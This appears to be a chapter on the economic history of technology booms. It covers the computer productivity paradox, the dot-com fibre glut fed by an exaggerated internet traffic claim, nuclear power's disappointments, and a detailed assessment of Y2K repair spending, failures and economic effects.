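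*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) sets out the three main explanations economists offered for why computers had not clearly raised measured productivity. The statistics might be missing real gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might be real but need much longer to arrive. Paul David favoured the third explanation, and his *Computer and Dynamo* had explicitly drawn the parallel with electricity (a dynamo is an electric generator). On this view, offices that put a computer on every desk but kept their old procedures were like mills that attached a motor to the old shafts.

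A simpler answer is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to raise growth much. David reports a calculation by Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, for the years 1987 to 1993. Companies' stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year, but the income from it was only about 0.9% of national income, so it added roughly 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Software added another 0.1 points. David accepts that this may be right but points out that it doesn't explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed.

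The comparison with electricity has a weakness as a forecast, because it sets no deadline after which the technology would count as a disappointment. David, who called himself a cautious optimist, warned that nothing guaranteed a gain and that companies could waste resources on "blind alleys".

### How a false traffic figure helped to fill the ground with fibre

The Nasdaq index rose by about 600% between 1995 and March 2000, then fell by 78% by October 2002. An investment of $100 in 1995 would have grown to about $700 at the peak and still been worth about $154 at the bottom, but people who bought near the peak had lost most of their money.

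One of the largest losses came from fibre-optic cable. Telecoms companies spent roughly $100 billion on new long-distance networks in the United States, and many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days appeared in a US Department of Commerce paper in April 1998. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010, *off-topic*) traces it through another company's paper to the chief scientist of UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. In a follow-up three days later, Odlyzko (2010, *Re*) explains that UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, not internet traffic. The claim exaggerated even that growth, since UUNET's published figures show its American capacity growing about sevenfold a year, while doubling every 100 days would mean more than twelvefold.

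The claim had some basis, since traffic doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that it roughly doubled once a year before and after this spurt. He also showed that traffic could not have doubled every three months for long, as a common version of the claim held. In six years it would have grown about 17 million-fold, enough for every internet user in the world to receive fairly good video day and night, but most users had slow dial-up modems and used them for less than an hour a day.

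Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold.

Carriers also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole networks, although most of the capacity in use carried telephone calls and companies' private data. Odlyzko's estimates of use and growth at the end of 1997 lead to a much lower forecast for the end of 2001:

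| Use of long-distance networks | Share at end of 1997 | Growth per year | Multiple after four years | Contribution to total (1997 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 16 | 1.6 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| All uses | 100% | | | 4.0 |

Demand grew about fourfold. Over the same years, the total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

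The false figure made reckless building look prudent. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which was laying fibre, cited it to financial analysts as proof that supply could not possibly catch up with demand. Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst, told investors that capacity created its own demand and that shares in telecoms companies were "good values at any price". Odlyzko had evidence from a Swiss university network against the claim that capacity created its own demand. After the network tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States, traffic rose above its trend only briefly. Over almost five years, it grew by a steady 88% a year.

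Even companies with realistic forecasts suffered. Global Crossing planned its first transatlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double each year, which was about right. But it also assumed that rivals would find it hard to follow, and many, inspired by the faster growth figure, laid their own cables. A costly expansion on land added to Global Crossing's problems, and it went bankrupt in 2002.

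### Equipment makers that lent to their own customers

Lending by suppliers made demand look even stronger. Equipment makers lent young carriers the money to buy their switches, and the carriers could repay it only if they found enough paying users. This was circular financing, like the deal between a chipmaker and a start-up described earlier, except that the supplier made a loan instead of buying shares.

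Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to the carrier Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. When a customer like this failed, the supplier had to write off the loan and also lost the customer's future orders.

The fibre glut left useful infrastructure behind, but perhaps less than people assume. Much of the fibre from around 2000 seems never to have carried data, because better fibre came on the market. But carriers had often buried several pipes and put cable in only one, and at least some later used the empty pipes for the new fibre. If AI companies overbuild, their buildings and power connections will probably keep their value longer than their chips.

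### Productivity rose before the crash and kept rising after it

The productivity gains that Solow could not find in the data finally appeared as share prices soared. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose by about 2.75% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, nearly twice the average of the previous 25 years. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the decade. This estimate includes both the use of computers, software and communications equipment and efficiency gains in computer manufacturing.

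Their method could exaggerate the role of computers in a boom. It assumes that every kind of equipment earns the same return after allowing for wear and falling prices. Personal computers lost value so quickly that in 1997 each one had to earn about 68% of its price in a year to match the return on other equipment: 30% to cover wear, 34% to cover the fall in prices, and 4% as the return itself. The method assumes all computers earned that much, including any that companies bought in a rush and hardly used. This is a real concern because Y2K also led companies to replace computers in these years. But such an error would change only how much of the growth in output per hour economists attribute to each source, not the total growth.

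Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued at the time that the lasting part of the productivity revival was mostly in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, and that much of the rest was a temporary effect of the booming economy. Contrary to his first claim, Fernald and Ramnath (2004) found in later industry data that most of the acceleration in total factor productivity came from outside the industries that produced computers, communications equipment and software. Wholesale and retail trade made particularly large gains.

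After the dot-com crash in 2000, investment in information technology dropped sharply and a recession followed. Productivity growth still rose to more than 3% a year in the early 2000s, though many analysts had expected it to slow.

Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, confirm that information technology drove the revival in productivity growth in the late 1990s but find that it contributed less after 2000. The industries whose profits had fallen furthest tended to make the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s, which suggests that companies under pressure were cutting costs, as Gordon had already argued. The crash did not reverse the gains of the late 1990s, and by pushing companies to cut costs it may have added to those of the early 2000s. But Oliner and colleagues doubted that cost cutting could support growth for long.

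The revival lasted about ten years. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) attributes more than 80% of the subsequent decline in labour productivity growth to manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade, which together accounted for only 28% of hours worked. It links the overall slowdown to industries that produce information technology or use it heavily, much the same industries where the earlier gains were concentrated.

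Many of the companies that gained from the internet had not seen their shares soar. A shop that used it to track stock better could sell more with the same staff, and would pass much of the saving on to shoppers because of competition. Investors who had paid for unused fibre did not share in these gains.

### Nuclear power and the problem of choosing successes

People pick railways, electricity and the internet as examples knowing that they succeeded, so a fair comparison also needs a heavily promoted technology that disappointed.

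Nuclear power was promoted as heavily as railways, electricity or the internet. David compares the excitement about computers with the early atomic age and its promise of power "too cheap to meter". The phrase comes from a 1954 speech by Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 large reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100. Utilities cancelled roughly half of the reactors they had ordered.

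Some investors lost heavily. In 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to build two reactors that it never finished. It was the largest municipal bond default in American history at the time.

Nuclear reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2000, and most of them ran for decades. But their power was never cheap enough to change how factories and offices worked, so there was no productivity surge like that of the 1920s.

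In 1975, a supporter of nuclear power could have made a reasonable-sounding but mistaken case for patience by pointing out that factory electricity had taken almost forty years to pay off. Utilities' own construction bills, already far above the original estimates, would have been a better guide to nuclear power's prospects.

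## Y2K: what was predicted, spent and observed

In the 1990s, organisations around the world spent $200 billion or more repairing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000. They were trying to avoid a loss, unlike the investors in railways, power stations and fibre, who hoped for a gain. Very little went wrong on that date or afterwards, and people still disagree about why.

### How two missing digits cause errors

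Suppose a customer opened a savings account in 1995 and the bank's program stores the year as 95. In 1999 the program calculates the account's age by subtracting 95 from 99, which gives 4. In 2000 it subtracts 95 from 00 and gets −95. If the account earns $40 a year in simple interest, the customer should have received $200 by 2000, but the program would deduct $3,800, or add $3,800 if it ignores minus signs.

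Errors like this did occur. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, mentions a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for one film, or $2.50 a day for a hundred years. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led the international Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte for several years, so he knew the problem well but also had a stake in it.

The fault could also put records in the wrong order or make valid dates look expired. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve as the latest bulletin, because 99 is greater than 00. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat that would expire in 2000, because its stock system read the year as 1900.

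Storing years as two digits was once a sensible way to save space. Early programmers stored data on punched cards that held only 80 characters, and memory was expensive. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, one byte, enough for a single digit, cost about $1 in the early 1960s, while by 1999 a dollar bought a million bytes. Programmers assumed their work would be replaced long before 2000. But companies kept the old programs and added to them, and newer programs had to exchange dates with the old ones, so two-digit years stayed in use after memory became cheap.

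Engineers also found two-digit years in embedded chips, which are small processors inside machines such as lifts, pumps and medical scanners. Some of these chips track the date to schedule maintenance or label records. A faulty chip could in principle stop a physical process, and many chips were hard to reach or modify. A British government report estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996.

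Correcting a single date was easy, but finding all the dates was much harder. A programmer could store all four digits of the year, or keep two and add a rule that 00 to 19 means 2000 to 2019 and anything higher belongs to the 1900s. With either fix, the savings account is 5 years old in 2000. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, the Canadian programmer Peter de Jager recalls that a bank might have more than 50,000 programs, and that changing the dates in one meant changing every program that supplied it with data. The whole job, usually called remediation, covered finding, repairing, replacing and testing the affected systems.

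### What forecasters expected

De Jager gave the best-known early warning in "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade magazine Computerworld in September 1993. He wrote that computers were meant to make life easier, but "what we have delivered is a catastrophe." He first estimated that repairs would cost $50 billion to $70 billion. The research firm Gartner later estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and Capers Jones, a software researcher, estimated more than $1.6 trillion, including over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages.

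Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, became the most prominent forecaster of economic harm. By 1998 he put the odds of a severe worldwide recession at 70%.

Engineers were often less gloomy. In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, gave his colleagues odds that he considered typical of people working on the problem (Anderson 1999, *The Millennium Bug*). He saw a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, and a 15% chance of something milder. He thought the most likely outcome, at 60%, was indirect harm to Britain through business failures abroad, and he gave a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

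Official assessments in 1999 were much calmer than Yardeni's. In February the Senate committee admitted that it could not predict what would happen, but it had no data to suggest a nationwide economic or social collapse. It thought a long national blackout unlikely and expected cash machines to work. It worried more about small firms, doctors' offices and other countries. From September the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), funded by the World Bank and working under the auspices of the United Nations, predicted few if any serious disruptions. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

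The quiet New Year is stronger evidence against some of these forecasts than others. In 1993, de Jager warned about what would happen if nobody acted, and people did act. By 1999 he was telling reporters that it would be safe to fly, and he spent New Year's Eve on a plane to prove it. Yardeni knew in 1998 that companies were spending heavily on repairs, but he still expected a recession. There was no worldwide recession in 2000, so his forecast looks wrong, though a sound 70% forecast can still miss by chance.

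### Who gained from alarm and who gained from calm

Consultants and equipment makers profited from alarm about Y2K. Thomas admits that they exaggerated the threat, and says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. De Jager's website sold advertising. Employees also used the alarm to request new equipment, including a microwave oven for the staff room of one Cambridge department.

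Many companies had reasons to play the problem down. Some told Senate staff privately that they would rather pay a fine for hiding their Y2K problems than see their share price fall. Governments feared bank runs and hoarding, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center describes public confidence as the main concern of the officials coordinating the work in the last months of 1999. Afterwards, these officials naturally wanted credit for a successful repair.

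The economist John Quiggin, a sceptic at the time, thinks incentives inside organisations mattered more than lobbying by consultants. A manager who argued against repairs would get little credit if nothing happened but most of the blame if something broke (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*). Repairing everything was safer, because a quiet New Year would look like success. The risk of lawsuits added to the pressure in the United States, where a company that had knowingly ignored the problem would have been easy to sue. Managers could therefore overspend even if nobody had lied to them.

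### What the repairs cost

On 1 January 2000, John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K work, told reporters that the world had spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, half of it in the United States. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* gives the federal share as more than $8.5 billion.

Other estimates are higher. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites the Commerce Department's estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, along with $134 billion from the research firm IDC and $150 billion to $225 billion from Gartner. IDC estimated the worldwide total at $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist put it at $500 billion. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion and says the evidence for it is poor.

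There was no agreed definition of Y2K spending. A company that replaced an ageing accounting system in 1998 could count the whole cost, or none of it if it had planned to buy a new system anyway. A common shortcut was to assume a cost of one dollar per line of code. Quiggin doubts the official Australian total of A$12 billion because the national government spent only A$544 million of it, despite being more thorough than most organisations.

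Companies kept raising their estimates of their own Y2K costs. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Over the same years, the cost of repairing each line of code fell steeply. It was $1 to $2 in 1996, and forecasters expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers were scarce, but automated tools cut it to a few cents. This drop matters when judging the countries that started late.

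### What went wrong

In its final report, published on 29 February 2000, the Senate committee counted hundreds of computer failures since New Year's Day. Most were corrected quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

Many Y2K failures were trivial or merely annoying. About 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and the tills at a Godiva chocolate shop in New York stopped for up to three hours. Police in Richland, Mississippi, sent hundreds of letters demanding payment of traffic fines, some of which drivers had already paid. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, by one day. In a more serious failure, the Pentagon lost the ability to process data from some of its spy satellites for two and a half hours, though Thomas blames a faulty repair rather than the original bug.

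The committee collected its examples from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not check each one or be sure that Y2K was the cause. Its list includes an unexplained half-hour power cut in Nevada. Thomas's list doesn't entirely match the committee's. He mentions 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, while the committee mostly describes minor faults at nuclear plants, apart from one in Ukraine that cut a plant's output by 45%.

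The worst known harm came from a laboratory system used by nine British hospitals. From January 2000, the system calculated pregnant women's ages incorrectly. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

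The largest forecasting error concerned embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 suggested that only 0.001%, or one in 100,000, would fail. If each of the world's 7 billion embedded systems counts as one chip, the earlier rate implies 140 million to 210 million failures and the later rate about 70,000. The lower figure is also a prediction, based on tests, but it fits the quiet New Year far better.

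Part of the gap between prediction and outcome arose because people used the word "failure" loosely. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates at all. Of those, 4%, or about three controllers, had a Y2K problem. Even a chip with a problem often did its main job. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that in power and telephone equipment, failure often meant that managers got incorrect information, not that customers lost service. For example, a pump that recorded the wrong year in its maintenance log would fail a Y2K test even though it still pumped water.

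### The preparedness paradox

A warning that leads to successful prevention looks mistaken afterwards, because nothing happened. This is called the preparedness paradox, and defenders of the Y2K repairs think it applies to their work. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, argues that people drew exactly the wrong lesson from Y2K because the repairs had succeeded.

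Successful repairs can make a real threat look exaggerated, but people can use the same argument to defend a false alarm. A quiet New Year is what one would expect if the repairs worked and also if there was little to repair, so it isn't evidence for either explanation over the other. More useful evidence comes from people who did not prepare, tests of unrepaired systems, and systems that nobody had repaired in time.

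### Quiggin's case against most of the spending

Quiggin treats the bug as real but argues that most organisations should have fixed problems as they appeared, as offices already did every week with other software errors. He calls this "fix on failure" and would have saved thorough repairs for the few systems that could not stop even briefly.

Quiggin's best evidence is that schools, small firms and whole countries did little to prepare and had few problems. In early 1999 a survey found that more than 40% of America's 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. The official American explanation for why they had few problems was that small firms had probably fixed their faults quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin points out that this is "fix on failure", and that it evidently worked.

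He also argues that equipment makers would have been foolish to let anything important depend on the date. A chip can lose the date whenever someone changes its battery, so a machine that needed the right date would have broken down long before 2000. This argument is strong, and it helps to explain why the chip forecasts were so inaccurate.

Quiggin's argument from the lack of failures in 1999 is weaker. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner had expected about 35% of all failures to occur that year. Since no critical systems had failed, Quiggin thought the best estimate for 2000 was zero. But accounting programs process future dates, while most embedded chips use only the current date, so their errors would not appear until 2000. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore much weaker evidence about equipment such as pumps than about accounting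 systems. It was also partly a result of the repairs.

Anderson's survey of Cambridge University is better evidence on small organisations, because it doesn't depend on comparing countries. The university consisted of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which resembled a large group of small businesses. Some treated patients, some ran particle accelerators and some were much like hotels. In 1998 and 1999 these organisations listed their systems and tested them or asked the suppliers about them. Most of the faulty systems only needed someone to reset the date after New Year. Others had faults that didn't matter, such as a heart monitor that put the wrong date on a tape that doctors read straight away.

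Some equipment would have failed without new software, and the university had to replace a few systems, including three burglar alarms. But Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously affected the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. He published this three weeks before the new year, so he did not have the benefit of hindsight. He had expected worse, and in 1996 he had bought a country house with a well, partly because of Y2K.

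### The case for the repairs

Engineers could find out what an unrepaired system would do by setting its clock forward. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility did this at one of its reactors, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler tried it at a car plant in Michigan in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The British army's Rapier missiles would not have fired. These tests show that the problem was not entirely a hoax, whatever the reason for the quiet New Year.

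The tests are weaker evidence of how much harm the faults would have done. The Swedish reactor's computers shut it down, which was inconvenient but safe. Chrysler could presumably have opened its gates by hand and set the clock back. A test also covers one system at a time, while the main fear was that thousands would fail on the same morning, with too few engineers to repair them.

Large organisations with their own software faced the greatest danger, because no outside supplier could repair it for them. In 1986, Anderson worked at a bank where his manager warned that a new accounting package would begin to fail in 1999, starting with 180-day deposits, since these would be the first to run into 2000. The bank's directors ignored the warning, and the bank later had to spend a very large sum to fix the problem. If a bank waits until its software miscalculates every customer's interest, it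 can't correct the error quickly.

Some users who had ignored free repairs from their suppliers ran into Y2K faults. Shops that had not updated their CyberCash payment software charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase, and a small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had not updated its bookkeeping program. These cases show that the fault was real and the repair worked, but a business could survive either problem.

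The Senate committee judged that the American spending was necessary because doing less would have been too risky, given the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999. That judgment concerns what was reasonable at the time, so the quiet New Year doesn't refute it. Thomas goes further and thinks the world narrowly avoided serious trouble.

### Countries that started late

Quiggin's main example is Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before the deadline, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Italy's failures were modest. Court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and about 20 small towns reported problems. Countries that had prepared for years reported similar failures.

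The people in charge of the repairs had predicted that poorly prepared countries would suffer, and were surprised when those countries mostly did not. The Senate committee had expected the good results in the United States but found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Koskinen said, "We expected we'd see more problems." Defenders of the repairs have several explanations, some more convincing than others.

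Late repairs are one of the better explanations for why countries that spent little on Y2K had few failures. The Senate committee thought outsiders underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Repairs had also become cheaper by then. Repairing 10 million lines of code cost $15 million at $1.50 a line but only $300,000 at three cents a line, so a country could spend little and still repair a lot.

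Italy also spent more than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology it had to repair. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. This weakens Quiggin's claim that European countries had done "little or nothing". But the comparison overstates the relative spending of countries that started late, because it leaves out what the United States had already spent since 1995. Spending also ranged from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a gap that cheaper repairs are unlikely to explain, and the only Bulgarian problem on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable.

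Late starters could also use repairs made elsewhere. Once Microsoft or a maker of hospital scanners had corrected a product for American customers, it could send the same correction to Italy. Quiggin replies that this makes no sense if every organisation needed to check every device, as officials had insisted. He also asks why Australia did not wait and use those repairs too. His first objection is good, but the second is only partly fair, because some country had to go first and a bank's own programs had no foreign version to copy. Still, Australia could probably have waited longer.

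Many organisations abroad set their clocks back. A computer set to 1972 shows the right days of the week for 2000, because the calendar repeats every 28 years when no leap year is skipped. The Senate committee says that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind. That explains how unprepared places avoided failures, but it also weakens the case for the full cost of the American programme, because a temporary repair that cost almost nothing was often good enough.

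Less automation is a reasonable explanation for very poor countries, where clerks could carry on with paper ledgers, but it fits Italy poorly. Quiggin adds that countries with older computers should have suffered more, since old programs were the most likely to store years as two digits. The Senate committee concedes that nobody knew much about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were, so the automation explanation is hard to test.

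Finally, many failures went unreported. Companies had no reason to publicize their mistakes, and 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, told the official international website that they had no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some. The counts are therefore too low everywhere, and comparing them between countries is risky. The collapse that some people expected can't be among the unreported failures, because nobody can hide a national blackout or a closed banking system. But there might be more cases like the Down's syndrome tests, in which a wrong answer looks normal and does harm for months.

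### Which fears were wrong, and what the money bought

The experience of unprepared countries and small firms is strong evidence against the fears that embedded chips would stop power and water supplies and that local failures would spread between networks. It also suggests that ordinary offices could have done far less to prepare. It is weak evidence about the risk to large banks and benefits agencies, because hardly any of them left their main systems unrepaired.

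The engineers' evidence shows that most big organisations finished their Y2K work in time. Many forecasters, including Yardeni, had assumed they would not, which was reasonable given how often large software projects run late. Thomas also accepts that systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, so a failure in one was less likely to make others fail.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the repairs were important and successful for programmers in large organisations with critical systems. He objects to what happened elsewhere, including at the government body on whose board he sat, where the recommended checks included the microwave ovens.

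Paying for Y2K repairs in advance could make sense for one organisation and not for another. Suppose a bank estimates a 5% chance that unrepaired dates will cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $50 million, so spending $30 million on repairs is sensible, even though the money will look wasted 19 times out of 20. A shop with a 20% chance of a fault that costs $500 to fix has an expected loss of $100, so it should not pay a consultant $5,000 to prevent it.

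Quiggin also claims that the evidence justified a cheaper approach by early 1999. By IDC's figures, however, the United States had spent about three-quarters of its $134 billion total before that year, leaving $34 billion spent in 1999. Stopping most of the work in the middle of 1999 might have saved an eighth of the total.

No one knows how much was wasted overall. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on the preparations, told Slate in 2009 that 80 to 90% of the money was well spent, while Quiggin thinks most of it was not. Neither had a study to cite. A useful study would have compared similar organisations that did and did not repair their systems, and added up what the failures cost. Australia's official report on its A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

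## Y2K spending in the economy and the comparison with AI

Whether or not the repairs were necessary, preparing for Y2K affected the economic statistics. Companies hired programmers, replaced computers early and stored extra supplies to prepare for possible problems on 1 January 2000, and some of this spending looked like growing demand for technology. Brown and Campbell (1999) analysed these effects for the US Commerce Department in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, about six weeks before that date.

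### Spending of about 0.3% of GDP

Brown and Campbell estimated that the United States would spend around $100 billion on Y2K between 1995 and 2001. They were confident that the total would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. They reprint a yearly breakdown from IDC, in which spending rises from $4.6 billion in 1995 to a peak of $31.9 billion in 1998, then falls to $28.9 billion in 1999.

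American GDP in 1999 was $9,256 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis press release *Gross Domestic Product* (April 2000). Y2K spending that year was therefore about 0.3% of GDP. Even if the true total was $150 billion, spending in the peak years would have been only about 0.5% of GDP.

Two estimates of Y2K spending from 1998 to 2000 are similar, although they used different methods. Federal Reserve analysts, who worked mainly from companies' financial filings, estimated $65 billion, and IDC's surveys imply $66 billion. The match is partly luck, because the analysts thought their figure for companies was probably too low, and IDC left out legal fees and chips in equipment other than computers. Even so, the agreement makes an error of several hundred per cent unlikely.

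### Repairs, early purchases and stockpiles

Y2K repairs took money away from other projects and, because unemployment was very low, usually took programmers away from them too. Suppose a bank's programmers cost $10 million a year. If they write a new lending system, statisticians count it as $10 million of investment, which is part of GDP. If they correct dates in the old system instead, the work is a running cost and adds nothing to GDP. The bank then also ends the year without a new system, which may hold back its productivity later. Repairs therefore made the economy look slightly weaker. Brown and Campbell expected productivity to benefit once the work ended, but thought the effect would be hard to measure because the spending was small and spread over several years.

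Early purchases had the opposite effect, and they are the only one of the three effects that can easily be mistaken for a technology boom. Suppose a company plans to spend $1 million on new computers in 2001 but buys them in 1999 because its old ones can't handle the year 2000. Investment is $1 million higher in 1999 and $1 million lower in 2001. Someone who looks only at 1999 will think that companies want more computers, when this company only bought the ones it had already planned to buy.

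Some companies also delayed purchases because they had tested their systems and didn't want to disturb them just before New Year. IBM reported slower installations of its more complex machines in the third quarter of 1999. In a Computerworld survey of 241 technology executives, 20% planned to stop all hardware, software and services purchases late in the year. So Y2K probably raised technology sales in 1998 and early 1999, lowered them at the end of 1999, and raised them again in early 2000 as the delayed orders went through.

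The third effect was stockpiling. GDP counts goods when someone produces them, even if they then sit in a warehouse. Suppose a wholesaler sells 100 generators every quarter. To be safe, it orders 130 in late 1999, then 70 in early 2000 while it sells the extra 30, and then 100 again. Its customers buy the same number throughout, but the factory's output rises by 30%, falls by 46% and then rises by 43%. Imported generators would not affect GDP this way, because statisticians subtract imports.

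Stockpiling can make the whole economy look stronger for a few months, but it mostly involves ordinary supplies. A steel industry economist quoted in the Chicago Fed's *Economic Outlook for Y2K is A-OK* (2000) thought some of the industry's recovery in late 1999 might have come from customers stockpiling.

### Growth around New Year 2000

Forecasters expected these effects to roughly cancel out. In a May 1999 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 37 forecasters predicted on average that Y2K would add 0.3% to GDP in 1999 and subtract 0.3% in 2000. Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal expected it to add about 0.4 percentage points to growth in the second half of 1999 and subtract nearly 0.7 points in the first half of 2000.

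At first there seemed to have been no slump. The Bureau of Economic Analysis initially put growth at an annual rate of 7.3% in the last quarter of 1999 and 5.4% in the first quarter of 2000. The revised figures, in *Real Gross Domestic Product* from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, are 6.7% and 1.5%, followed by 7.5% in the second quarter. Stockpiling would produce this pattern of a rise, a dip and a rebound. Average growth fell from about 6% in the second half of 1999 to 4.5% in the first half of 2000, a slightly larger drop than the Journal's economists had expected from Y2K alone.

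The match is weak evidence, however, because quarterly growth often changes this much. Growth dropped again, from 7.5% to 0.4%, between the second and third quarters of 2000, when there was no deadline to prepare for. By the Bureau's first estimates, changes in inventories added 1.24 percentage points to growth in late 1999 and subtracted 1.39 points in early 2000, a swing of 2.6 points. Their contribution had swung by 4.4 points in the first half of 1998, also without a deadline. Companies also kept adding to their inventories in early 2000, though more slowly, whereas Brown and Campbell had expected them to run inventories down. Defence spending also jumped and then fell, which accounts for another 1.7 points of the swing in growth.

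There are better signs that companies delayed technology purchases. In the same first estimates, growth in business investment in equipment and software slowed from 15.7% to 4% at the end of 1999, then rose to 23.7%. That fits a freeze on purchases before New Year followed by a rush of orders, but it doesn't show how much spending companies had brought forward into the preceding years. The Economic Report of the President's *Macroeconomic Policy and Performance* (2000) attributes part of the computer boom of 1999 to Y2K replacements but doesn't estimate how much.

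### Did the end of Y2K spending cause the technology slump?

American companies cut their technology investment sharply in 2001, a year after the dot-com crash began. If many had replaced their computers early because of Y2K, they would have needed fewer new ones around then. Part of the slump could therefore have been a delayed effect of Y2K rather than a result of lost faith in the internet.

The timing doesn't fit well. The table sets IDC's estimates of Y2K spending beside the growth in technology investment that Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, reports from official data:

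| Year | Y2K spending | Change from previous year | Growth in technology investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $28.9 billion | −$3.0 billion | 15.3% |
| 2000 | $5.2 billion | −$23.7 billion | 16.0% |
| 2001 | $0.6 billion | −$4.6 billion | −16.6% |

Y2K spending almost disappeared in 2000, but technology investment grew slightly faster that year than in 1999. One reason is that most Y2K money went to staff and services. By IDC's figures, only about 27% went to hardware and software, so the end of Y2K work removed roughly $6 billion of purchases in 2000, while total technology investment rose by $54 billion.

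Mark Doms, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, concludes that Y2K played at most a minor role in technology investment. In 1998, when Y2K spending peaked, companies spent $4.8 billion of their $140 billion software budget and $3.2 billion of their $165 billion hardware budget on Y2K. These figures depend on what companies chose to call Y2K spending, but even if the true amount was three times as large, it would have been only 8% of technology investment. Y2K purchases are therefore unlikely to have seriously distorted estimates of how much computers added to productivity in the late 1990s.

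Early purchases could still have mattered more in 2001 than Doms allows. IDC's proportions imply that companies bought about $17 billion of hardware and software for Y2K in 1998 and 1999. If they would otherwise have bought all of it in 2001, the missing purchases would explain about half of that year's fall. That is an extreme assumption, because companies would have bought some of it in other years and probably would not have bought some of it at all without Y2K. Doms also estimates that telecoms companies made more than two-thirds of the cuts, and they had a much stronger reason than Y2K to cut spending, because they had built far more capacity than they could use.

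Jonathan McCarthy of the New York Fed gives Y2K more weight in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*. He points out that computers and software added only half as much to the growth of equipment investment in 2000 as in 1999, and he names both Y2K and the internet bubble as important causes. But his figures adjust for falling prices, and computer prices fell more slowly in 2000. According to Doms's figures, companies' dollar spending on computers grew faster in 2000 than in 1999. The slowdown in software is more convincing, because growth in dollar spending also halved, from 24.1% to 12.2%. However, internet companies also began to run out of money in 2000, and McCarthy doesn't separate the two causes.

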